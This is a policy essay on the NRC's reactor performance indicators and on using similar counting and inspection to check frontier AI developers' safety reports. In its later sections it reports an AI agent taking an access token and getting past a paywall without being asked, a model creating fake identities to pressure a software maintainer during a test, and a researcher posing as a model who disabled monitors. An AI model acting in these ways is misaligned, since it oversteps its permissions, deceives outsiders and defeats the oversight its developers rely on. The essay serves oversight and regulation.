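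The rate is low partly because few indicators are near a threshold. If a licensee left out a reactor's only scram, the indicator would be wrong, but it would be green with or without that scram. For a reactor that runs most of the year, leaving out one scram hides a white result only if there were exactly four.

If scrams happen independently and at random, about 1.5 percent of reactors that average one scram a year will have exactly four in a given year, compared with only about 0.16 percent of reactors that average half a scram. If the average fell from one to one-half, the number of hidden white results would fall by about 90 percent even if licensees left out scrams just as carelessly as before. King wrote in 2026 that very few errors had moved a plant in the Action Matrix. That was partly because plants were having fewer events.

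King gave no number for those errors, or for the "very few" violations and findings that inspectors had documented under the procedure since 2000. Violations are a poor measure of mistakes because the NRC normally classes errors that leave an indicator's colour unchanged as minor and omits them from its reports. The NRC's *Consolidated Response to the 2011 Reactor Oversight Process External Survey* (2012) includes an objection to this practice from an NRC employee, who argued that inspectors could enforce accuracy only if they found the one error that would have pushed a plant across a threshold.

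The NRC at first used a broader measure, which added the number of data corrections that licensees submitted to the number of questions about the guideline. The total fell during the first year, apart from a jump in the last quarter of 2000, which staff attributed mainly to unclear rules for the old indicator of safety-system downtime. An error rate cannot be calculated from this total because it mixes mistakes with questions. By 2009 the NRC's yearly metric covered only the questions. Licensees still mention corrections in their comments on the NRC website, so a reader could count the ones they disclose.

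### What auditors examined

The NRC's inspector general, who audits the agency independently, did not test any indicator data for the *Audit of NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2016). The auditors said they aimed to assess how well the process discovers problems at plants, but they examined only the wording of the reactor safety inspection procedures and how staff understood it. They interviewed 41 inspectors and managers and watched inspections at nine plants.

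In the NRC's manual, "should" leaves the choice to the inspector, but 37 percent of the inspectors interviewed for the audit, about seven of 19, read such words as an instruction. Under the 2026 rules, resident inspectors "should" check an indicator when an event may have affected it, which means the check is now optional. Some will probably treat it as compulsory while others skip it, unless the NRC has trained them since the audit to read the word the same way.

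The NRC's *ROP Program Evaluations and Stakeholder Feedback* lists 12 independent evaluations completed between 1999 and 2008. They include a report by Congress's auditors, three audits by the inspector general and the work of a task force on the Davis-Besse plant. Judging by their titles, none audited the indicator data. The published evidence on accuracy therefore comes mainly from the inspectors whose checks are being evaluated. Their low error counts could mean that licensees made few errors or that inspectors missed them.

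### Fewer white indicators

An indicator can be accurate without being informative. King reported that the average yearly number of indicators worse than green was 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Plants may have improved that much, or the thresholds may have become too loose to distinguish good plants from mediocre ones. The evidence partly supports both explanations.

Plants improved over the period: scrams roughly halved, and King found fewer accident precursors and fewer inspection findings above green. Thirteen reactors closed and four started or restarted during that time, but the trends were essentially the same when measured per reactor. King attributed some of the drop in findings to new thresholds for security findings, and much of it to plant modifications that made any given failure less risky.

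The 86 percent figure nevertheless makes the improvement look larger than it was. A white scram indicator is an extreme result, and extreme results become much rarer when the average falls a little. If reactors average one scram a year, about 1.9 percent will have four or more in a given year, compared with about 0.18 percent if they average half a scram a year. Halving the number of scrams would therefore remove about 90 percent of white results, even if licensees counted scrams the same way as before.

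The same arithmetic shows that a threshold from the 1990s can do little to distinguish between plants today. The table assumes that the average reactor has half a scram a year and runs for most of the year.

| A reactor's true average, scrams per year | Compared with other reactors | Chance that it turns white in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Average | 0.2 percent |
| 1 | Twice the average | 2 percent |
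| 2 | Four times the average | 14 percent |
| 3 | Six times the average | 35 percent |

A reactor that scrams four times as often as the others would stay green in about six years out of seven. One NRC employee complained in the 2011 survey that a plant needed eight times the national average number of scrams to turn white, which is correct if the average is half a scram. The employee added that some indicators had never turned white at any plant.

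NRC staff replied that they had designed the process to maintain the level of safety the industry had reached by 1995–1997, not to raise it. The Commission had agreed to measure plants against that period. For safety system functional failures, for example, staff set the threshold at the industry average plus one standard deviation, using data from July 1995 to June 1997. In 2000 they raised it from five to six for boiling water reactors. If the aim is to detect a return to the performance of the 1990s, a long run of green results is a success, but it does not show that all green plants are equally good.

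The published values give more detail than the colours, because a reactor with three scrams and one with none are both green. In the 2011 survey, an industry respondent asked the NRC to publish quartiles so that plants could see how they ranked. Staff declined because they did not consider it the NRC's job to help companies compare themselves, and said anyone could download the data and make the comparison.

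All five responses to the 2009 survey came from the industry, and Franovich reported that most wanted the NRC to treat a growing number of green indicators as an overall improvement. In replies that the NRC published, NEI described the indicators as standards that the industry strives to exceed. Southern Nuclear, which operates several reactors, asked the agency to check whether the thresholds were still appropriate. It also wanted a failure to count against a plant for 12 months instead of 36, so a review would not necessarily make the indicators stricter.

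The combined ratings, which include inspection findings, have moved the same way. Environmental Protection reported in *NRC* (2009) that about 83 percent of plants needed only the basic level of inspection at the end of 2008. Another 14 reactors were one category lower, three needed significant attention and one needed the highest level of inspection. For 2025, the figure for basic inspection was 95 percent, and no reactor was below the second category. The NRC now has few low ratings to help it decide where inspectors should spend extra time.

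If, as King wrote, every indicator above green in the past decade involved a plant transient, the indicators for emergency drills, worker exposure and radioactive releases probably stayed green throughout. The NRC also has few independent ways to learn of mistakes in those areas. The colours alone cannot show whether a decade of green there reflects excellent performance, generous thresholds or errors that nobody found.

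### Whether the indicators warned of trouble

The best-known failure came in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking coolant had corroded a deep cavity in the reactor vessel's steel lid while the plant's indicators were green.

An indicator did point to a real weakness at the Perry plant, also in Ohio. The plant moved to the third column of the Action Matrix in the second quarter of 2011 because of a white finding and a white indicator, both in occupational radiation safety. Inspectors returned in November 2012 and concluded that the licensee had not resolved all the problems. When the NRC applies the matrix, it deducts an event from an indicator if a significant finding has the same cause. The two white results therefore presumably had separate causes, which makes them stronger evidence of a weakness.

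UCS, often a critic of the NRC, cites the scram indicator as a useful early warning. Salem Unit 2's indicator turned white after a fourth unplanned scram in the second quarter of 2016. In *Reactor Oversight Process*, UCS argues that such a result gives warning before declining performance increases the risk of an accident. It also prefers quarterly ratings to the earlier system, in which the NRC rated each plant about every two years. However, by the time the indicator turns white, the plant has already had four scrams.

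The NRC's own staff were divided at first. In 2001 they split evenly on whether the indicators gave an adequate indication of declining safety. Later surveys were more favourable, though support slipped in 2012:

| Share of NRC staff respondents who agreed | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators show declining safety performance | 43% | 45% | 58% | 61% | 71% | 65% |
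| Indicators help identify plants that perform unusually | not asked | not asked | 61% | 65% | 73% | 69% |

The results are not entirely comparable across years, because the staff changed "adequate" to "objective" in the first question in 2008 and the number of respondents varied, from 266 in 2006 to 159 in 2008. In both 2010 and 2012, many respondents commented that the indicators were less effective at revealing decline because licensees could manage them. Many also thought that the thresholds were too lenient to identify outliers. These are opinions, but they come from agency employees, including people who see the plants every day.

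A better test would compare earlier indicator values at plants where inspectors later found serious problems with values at plants where they did not. The NRC did something similar for 17 reactors when it chose the original indicators, but it compared the indicator values with its existing judgements of those plants, not with later events.

In its reply to the 2011 survey, the NRC said that it had designed the process to respond to problems that plants had already demonstrated, and had never meant the indicators to predict performance. A green indicator confirms only that performance in the area it measures is within the expected range. The agency's yearly metrics set a broader goal for the indicators, "timely indication of declining plant performance". The NRC tracked that goal by counting indicators that jumped more than one colour at once, for example from green to yellow. It counted one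 in the first year and none from 2008 to 2013. This measure would miss a plant that got worse while its indicators stayed green.

### Behaviour that satisfies the count

A licensee can keep an indicator green by running the plant better or by arranging its work to fit the indicator's definition. The NRC expected the second approach from the start. In October 2000 it asked inspectors to send headquarters a feedback form whenever they saw an indicator cause unintended consequences, and it planned to count the forms each year. It also planned to ask licensees whether the indicators were leading to bad decisions.

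The first round of comments described several such incentives. Entergy, which operates several reactors, warned that the old downtime indicator might encourage plants to "stack" maintenance by doing several jobs in the same period. This keeps the counted hours down but can leave more equipment out of service at once. The State of New Jersey thought that plant owners would do everything possible to get rid of any result that was not green. NRC staff were concerned about the indicator for unplanned power changes, and the agency considered testing a replacement.

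The Mitigating Systems Performance Index replaced the downtime indicator but did not entirely remove the incentive to schedule maintenance jobs at the same time. The index adds up each train's downtime separately, so taking two trains out together raises it no more than taking them out one after the other, although the plant is more vulnerable while both are out. Licence conditions limit such overlaps, and NRC inspectors also review how plants manage maintenance risk.

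The power-change indicator and its 72-hour rule also remain in use. In their analyses of the indicator programme for 2000–2001, 2009, 2010, 2012 and 2013, NRC staff named no plant that had delayed a power reduction to get past the 72 hours, and no crew that had hesitated over a manual scram. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because logs do not show why operators delayed a reduction, and a few seconds' hesitation before a scram may leave no record.

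The most specific accusations came from an unnamed NRC employee in the 2011 survey, who alleged that licensees had deliberately been slow to submit FAQs so that older events would drop out of an indicator before a new one counted. The employee said Fort Calhoun and Wolf Creek had done this repeatedly over four years, and also claimed that licensees changed their risk models when the Mitigating Systems Performance Index was about to turn white. The NRC published the comments without confirming them. The two colour-changing errors at Wolf Creek in 2010 show that its data needed correcting, but not that anyone had delayed an FAQ on purpose.

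NRC staff replied that they pursue findings or enforcement if a licensee delays maintenance at the expense of safety to protect an indicator. They asked for real examples of harm to maintenance, and directed people with evidence of deliberate delay to the agency's allegations programme. They also said the Mitigating Systems Performance Index had led licensees to make plant modifications that improved safety. An incentive to keep an indicator low can improve safety if the easiest way to do so is to fix the equipment.

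Licensees also argue that the indicators distort behaviour. In the first-year survey, NEI warned that closer scrutiny of planned downtime could penalise plants for sensible maintenance. Duke argued in 2019 that counting the Brunswick leak could encourage operators to reduce pressure in a less controlled way. In both cases the industry wanted less to be counted, whereas the NRC employees who complained about managed numbers wanted stricter thresholds.

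Some of the channels for such reports still exist. The NRC has a feedback programme for its staff, and in 2025 it worked through 21 forms about radiation safety inspections (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*). Those forms concerned inspection procedures, not indicators. The surveys have been less regular. The agency ran no survey in 2013, so it marked the opinion-based metrics as not applicable.

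### The redesign that the NRC dropped

A new set of indicators could have addressed the problem that the existing ones rarely cross the threshold from green to white. NRC staff started work on a new set but dropped the plan soon afterward, in 2025, when industry representatives told them that the agency already had access to the plant data it needed.

The industry's argument has some force. If the NRC can obtain operating data directly, it can calculate its own measures, and a licensee's counting errors matter less. But published indicators with fixed definitions let residents near a plant see the same number as the regulator and know when it should trigger an inspection. If inspectors use plant data informally, outsiders cannot tell which data they looked at or what they would have considered a problem. The NRC has also kept the existing indicators, so plants' ratings still depend on numbers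 that licensees report.

The staff planned instead to review individual indicators case by case from January 2026, but few results are visible so far. Aird's April 2026 summary, which covers 2025, does not mention these reviews. That same month, Riti, representing the industry, asked the NRC to abolish the indicator for complicated scrams, which Susquehanna's licensee had misreported.

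## Which parts could be used to check AI developers' reports

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems, now report on safety under several laws and their own policies. Like reactor licensees, they collect the evidence and write the reports themselves. Outsiders check these reports much less often than the NRC checks reactor data, even after the changes of 2026, and usually only when a company invites them.

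### What developers report and who can check it

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, puts the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it yearly. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, they must publish its capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

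Other reports go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. All frontier developers must tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The public cannot obtain the incident reports under public-records law, and the office's yearly report on them to the governor and legislature leaves out names.

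According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. However, California has no inspectors who compare the statements with company records. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for this. The group expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

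The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model that could pose systemic risk. They also have to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under Articles 91, 92 and 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can use these powers to investigate a particular concern, but they do not set a schedule of routine checks.

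New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release, and some publish broader risk reports. The outside checks in these documents depend on the company's consent. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for the model's system card under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary of its results, Anthropic had the chance to edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

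### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the closest any outsider has come to checking an AI developer's safety report against its internal data. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections of it, and its access differed greatly between them.

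METR's staff had only Anthropic's internal version of the report when they reviewed its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR did much more to check the section on how far AI is speeding up AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews, studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage, and read the private version of the risk report. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic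 could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work.

Anthropic's public report described a significant gain in research speed from AI, though less than a doubling, while its private report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

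A reactor licensee would not have had this choice of wording. Under the nuclear guideline, it would round 1.97 to the precision of the threshold, and the rules would specify in advance whether 2.0 counted as crossing it. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

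In a companion study, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

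Readers cannot check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was still able to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

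The NRC also publishes little of the evidence behind its indicator checks, as the Susquehanna report showed. But the NRC, not the licensee, decides what to withhold, and inspectors don't need the licensee's permission to see a record.

### A duty of accuracy

The duty of accuracy is the easiest of the NRC's tools to apply to AI developers, and California law already includes much of it. The main differences are that the nuclear rule also requires information to be complete and that the NRC can act on an honest mistake. California bans misleading statements, which may include some omissions, but it excuses reasonable errors.

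In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic counted one missing answer as a negative one in a staff survey about whether its model could automate research. METR (2026) found the mistake while reviewing the report. It also judged the survey too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion, although it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. A reactor licensee that learned of such an error would have to correct the data and look for the cause, but SB 53 probably does not require a developer to correct one miscounted answer.

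A strict duty could also backfire. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing many things it did not have to, some of them alarming. A company that faced heavy penalties for any mistake in a voluntary report would write a shorter one. The NRC deals with this problem by treating most honest errors as non-cited violations, with no fine. An AI regulator could likewise require companies to correct wrong numbers promptly, and penalize only those that hide them or knowingly leave them uncorrected.

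### A shared counting guideline

AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear reporting guideline. Each writes its own safety policy, sets its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risks from automated AI research and from novel biological and chemical weapons, and its table of contents also lists updated thresholds for both. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the changes, but a reactor licensee cannot revise a threshold itself, and everyone knows when a new definition takes effect.

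Setting thresholds would be harder for AI than it was for reactors. The NRC set the green-white threshold so that about 95 percent of roughly 100 plants would fall on the green side. There are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers, too few for a 95th percentile to mean much. Tests of what models can do also soon become too easy. Anthropic's models already score too near the top of the company's best task-based evaluations for those tests to distinguish them.

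Counts of events would stay comparable for longer than test scores, because a model's unauthorised access to a computer system means the same thing from one year to the next. The same measurements can also be made at different companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month.

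Anyone writing an AI guideline would have to be careful about copying nuclear definitions. Anthropic disclosed in August that a classifier, software that screens for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. An indicator of safeguard downtime should count those months, but the Mitigating Systems Performance Index leaves out the time before staff discover a fault, so under its rule they would count as zero. The nuclear index partly makes up for this by counting the fault as a failure, and plants find hidden faults by testing standby equipment on a schedule. An AI version would need similar tests or a different rule.

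The AI industry would probably have to help write the guideline, as the Nuclear Energy Institute did for reactors, because its engineers know what the logs contain. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could produce a draft. The risk of a lenient guideline would be greater than in the nuclear case, because no AI regulator in the United States yet has the staff or experience to argue for stricter counting rules.

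### Recounting from company records

Staff at AI developers keep many records for purposes other than safety reporting. Engineers record when a model goes into use so that they can reverse a change that causes problems. Security teams log network traffic, the finance department tracks computing costs, and on-call staff write notes for the next shift. An inspector could use any of these records to check a number in a safety report.

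METR's assessment relied on one such record, the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the acceleration is much harder to see without the unreleased models.

The method would work less well for AI developers than for reactor operators because AI incidents usually leave no independent physical trace. A reactor scram takes a large power station off the grid, but when an AI agent reads a file it should not have opened, the only evidence may be a log on the developer's own servers, which staff could delete and the agent might be able to alter. Developers could reduce this risk by immediately copying logs to storage that neither the agents nor the teams under review can edit.

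Logs also contain only what the monitoring software detects. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI model, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the researcher's own notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had covered them. A recount based on alerts would still have missed whatever got past the monitors.

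Evaluators also need to return to check that developers have fixed the problems they found. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. Inspectors at a reactor can check such a correction during their ordinary work.

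### Inspectors on site

METR evaluators working inside AI companies have access similar to a resident inspector's, but not the same legal position. A resident inspector stays for years, doesn't need an invitation to enter, and is paid by the government. METR depends on companies to let it back in, and has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

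A government would need a law to give resident inspectors at AI companies access to staff, internal messages and logs. It would also need inspectors who understood what they saw, and the companies offer such people much higher pay. METR's team spent about 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week, answering one question at one company. The NRC staff's 2026 plan allowed 1,245 hours for a year of baseline inspection at a two-reactor site.

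Secrecy makes it harder to publish a developer's information than to let an inspector read it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the models by codename. A government inspector could read everything under similar rules and publish only a short conclusion, much as the NRC publishes a colour for most indicators without the underlying records.

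California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a private alternative in which the state would approve independent organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Supporters saw this as a way to recruit expertise that the state lacked. Critics objected to the legal protection and to verifiers competing for business from the companies they certified. The nuclear system avoids this competition because licensees cannot choose their inspectors.

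Voluntary access may still improve. Following Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators, Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future engagements with the company to have different terms. But after its first such review, in 2025, METR conceded that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Voluntary reviews are therefore most useful for finding honest mistakes and overconfident arguments.

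### Disputed cases, public marks and escalation

A public log of disputed cases would cost little and help developers count incidents in the same way. The nuclear log works because each entry describes an event, gives both sides' arguments and explains the ruling. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's web page for reports under SB 53, lets developers submit incidents confidentially, and an anonymised yearly summary will not show how borderline cases were decided. Cal OES could publish rulings without company names, although readers would often guess the company because there are so few. It would also have to leave out details that could help an attacker, as the NRC does with security questions.

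Such a log could start before any law requires it. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed publicly about whether a result of 1.97 was below the threshold or roughly at it. An agreed record of that dispute, including a ruling on how to round, would settle the question for the next report.

The NRC replaces a doubtful indicator's colour with a "D". This is harder to copy, because AI regulators have no public table of values to mark. Developers publish system cards and risk reports on their own websites, and a reader who downloads one may never learn that an outsider disputed a claim in it. If developers reported a few numbers in a standard form, a regulator could publish them and mark any that were under review. The regulator would need to keep the marks current, which the NRC failed to do for the Davis-Besse sirens. Until such a table exists, developers could put the reviewer's objection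 beside the disputed sentence.

Escalation requires the most new law. When the NRC loses trust in a number, it can collect the data itself or inspect the plant more. The European Commission could do something similar by demanding documents and evaluating the model. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties but has no inspection programme to expand. METR can only publish its objections or stop working with the company. After METR's assessment, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an idea Mowshowitz supports. A subpoena could produce the redacted evidence once but would not give anyone a reason to trust the numbers the company reports later.

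### A worked example: counting serious incidents

Suppose a regulator asked every frontier developer for a quarterly count of serious safety incidents. The guideline might define one as an event in which:

- a developer's model gained access to a system or data without permission, deceived someone outside the company, or disabled a safeguard; or
- a safeguard named in the developer's latest risk report failed for more than 24 hours.

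An incident would count whether or not it caused harm, and it would be counted in the quarter when the developer discovered it. An event during a test would not count if all its effects stayed inside the test environment. More than two incidents in a quarter would lead to an outside inspection. These limits are invented, but two real events show how quickly such a definition would lead to disputes.

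In the first incident, while working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude obtained an access token and got past a paywall to collect vote totals for the state of Georgia. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report by the news site Axios, Anthropic confirmed that nobody had asked Claude to do this. Anthropic says that Claude did not reach any voter registration system or individual voter records. The incident would count even if a developer argued that anyone could have bought the same totals, because the definition depends on permission, not on how sensitive the data are.

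The second event took place during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. A developer could leave the event out because it happened in a test, or because another organisation was running the model. It counts under the definition because the pressure reached a real person outside the test. The guideline would need another sentence saying that the developer reports the incident, whoever was running the model.

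California probably would not require developers to report either event. Its definition of a reportable incident covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls, and most of the other categories require death or injury.

Now take a hypothetical developer that reports two incidents for July to September. An inspector goes through the records and finds four events that might count:

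| Event | Developer's count | Correct count | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July: an agent gets past a paywall | 1 | 1 | The company's network log and the website owner's server log |
| 19 August: in an outside test, an agent emails a real programmer under a false name | 0 | 1 | The tester's log and the programmer's complaint |
| 3 September: a screening filter fails for 30 hours | 1 | 1 | The history of software changes and the on-call engineer's notes |
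| 20 September: an agent deletes files that it had permission to edit | 0 | 0 | The agent's permissions on that date |
| Total | 2 | 3 | |

The correct total is three, so the developer should get an inspection that its own report would not have triggered. The mistake resembles classifying an unplanned scram as planned. If staff closed the August case as "test activity", the incident database would match the reported count, and an inspector who compared only those two would find nothing wrong.

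Random sampling would be little help, because if the company had 400 security tickets that quarter and the inspector opened 40, the chance of picking the August one would be 10 percent. The inspector would do better to ask for a list of all outside tests and read complaints from strangers. Three of the records in the table come from outside the company: the website owner's server log, the tester's log and the programmer's complaint. An incident can therefore leave independent evidence if it involves an outsider, but not if it stays inside the developer's systems.

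Inspectors could estimate how many incidents went unnoticed by staging some, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. If monitors catch 12 of 20 staged incidents, or 60 percent, and real incidents are about as easy to catch, then three recorded incidents suggest that about five took place. The estimate is rough, because a model hiding its actions may be harder to catch than a person following a test plan.

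The count also gives developers a reason to monitor their agents less closely, since those that monitor more closely will find more incidents and look worse. The scram indicator doesn't create this incentive because nobody can overlook a scram. Publishing the detection rate next to the count would help, since a developer with three incidents and a 60 percent detection rate might be doing better than one with a single incident and a 10 percent rate.

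A developer that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more incidents. The NRC deals with the equivalent problem for reactors by dividing scrams by critical hours. AI incidents could similarly be divided by hours of agent operation, but someone would have to verify those hours, because overstating them would lower the reported incident rate.

### The case against copying the NRC

Speed is a serious objection. METR's November review covered models that Anthropic had in mid-July, almost four months earlier. Its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, and by the time they appeared on 9 November, METR was already referring readers to its newer assessment. The NRC could spend more than two years on the scram at Nine Mile Point because the reactor changed little in that time. An AI developer may replace a model several times in the same period. Quarterly reporting would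 be too slow for some purposes, and disputes would need to be settled within weeks.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem for checking AI developers than nuclear operators, who lose little if a rival learns their coolant leakage. How much AI speeds up a developer's research is a safety indicator, but it is also among the most valuable facts the developer has. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them could increase the danger that the report is about. Government inspectors could examine the evidence privately, which would protect the secrets but require the public to trust the inspectors.

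Companies would also bear a cost, which would be small for large developers compared with what they spend on training models, but detailed record-keeping could burden smaller ones. SB 53 already applies its heaviest duties only to companies above the revenue limit, and a counting system could use the same limit.

The NRC, which has decades of experience, has just stopped routinely recounting most indicators, and opponents could cite this against similar checks on AI developers. However, the NRC cut the yearly check only after 25 years in which inspectors had found very few errors that mattered. It also kept its resident inspectors, the rule on accuracy and the power to take over a doubtful number.

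AI developers have no such record. METR has published reviews of the automated-research section in two Anthropic risk reports. In the first it found a miscount, and in the second a public statement that made the acceleration sound smaller than the private figures suggested. It did not dispute in either review that the catastrophic risk was low. Two reviews of one company's most contested section cannot give an error rate for the industry, but they give little reason to assume that the rate is as low as it was for reactors. A regulator could measure the rate by recounting a few random numbers at each developer every year, then use the results to decide whether to check less.
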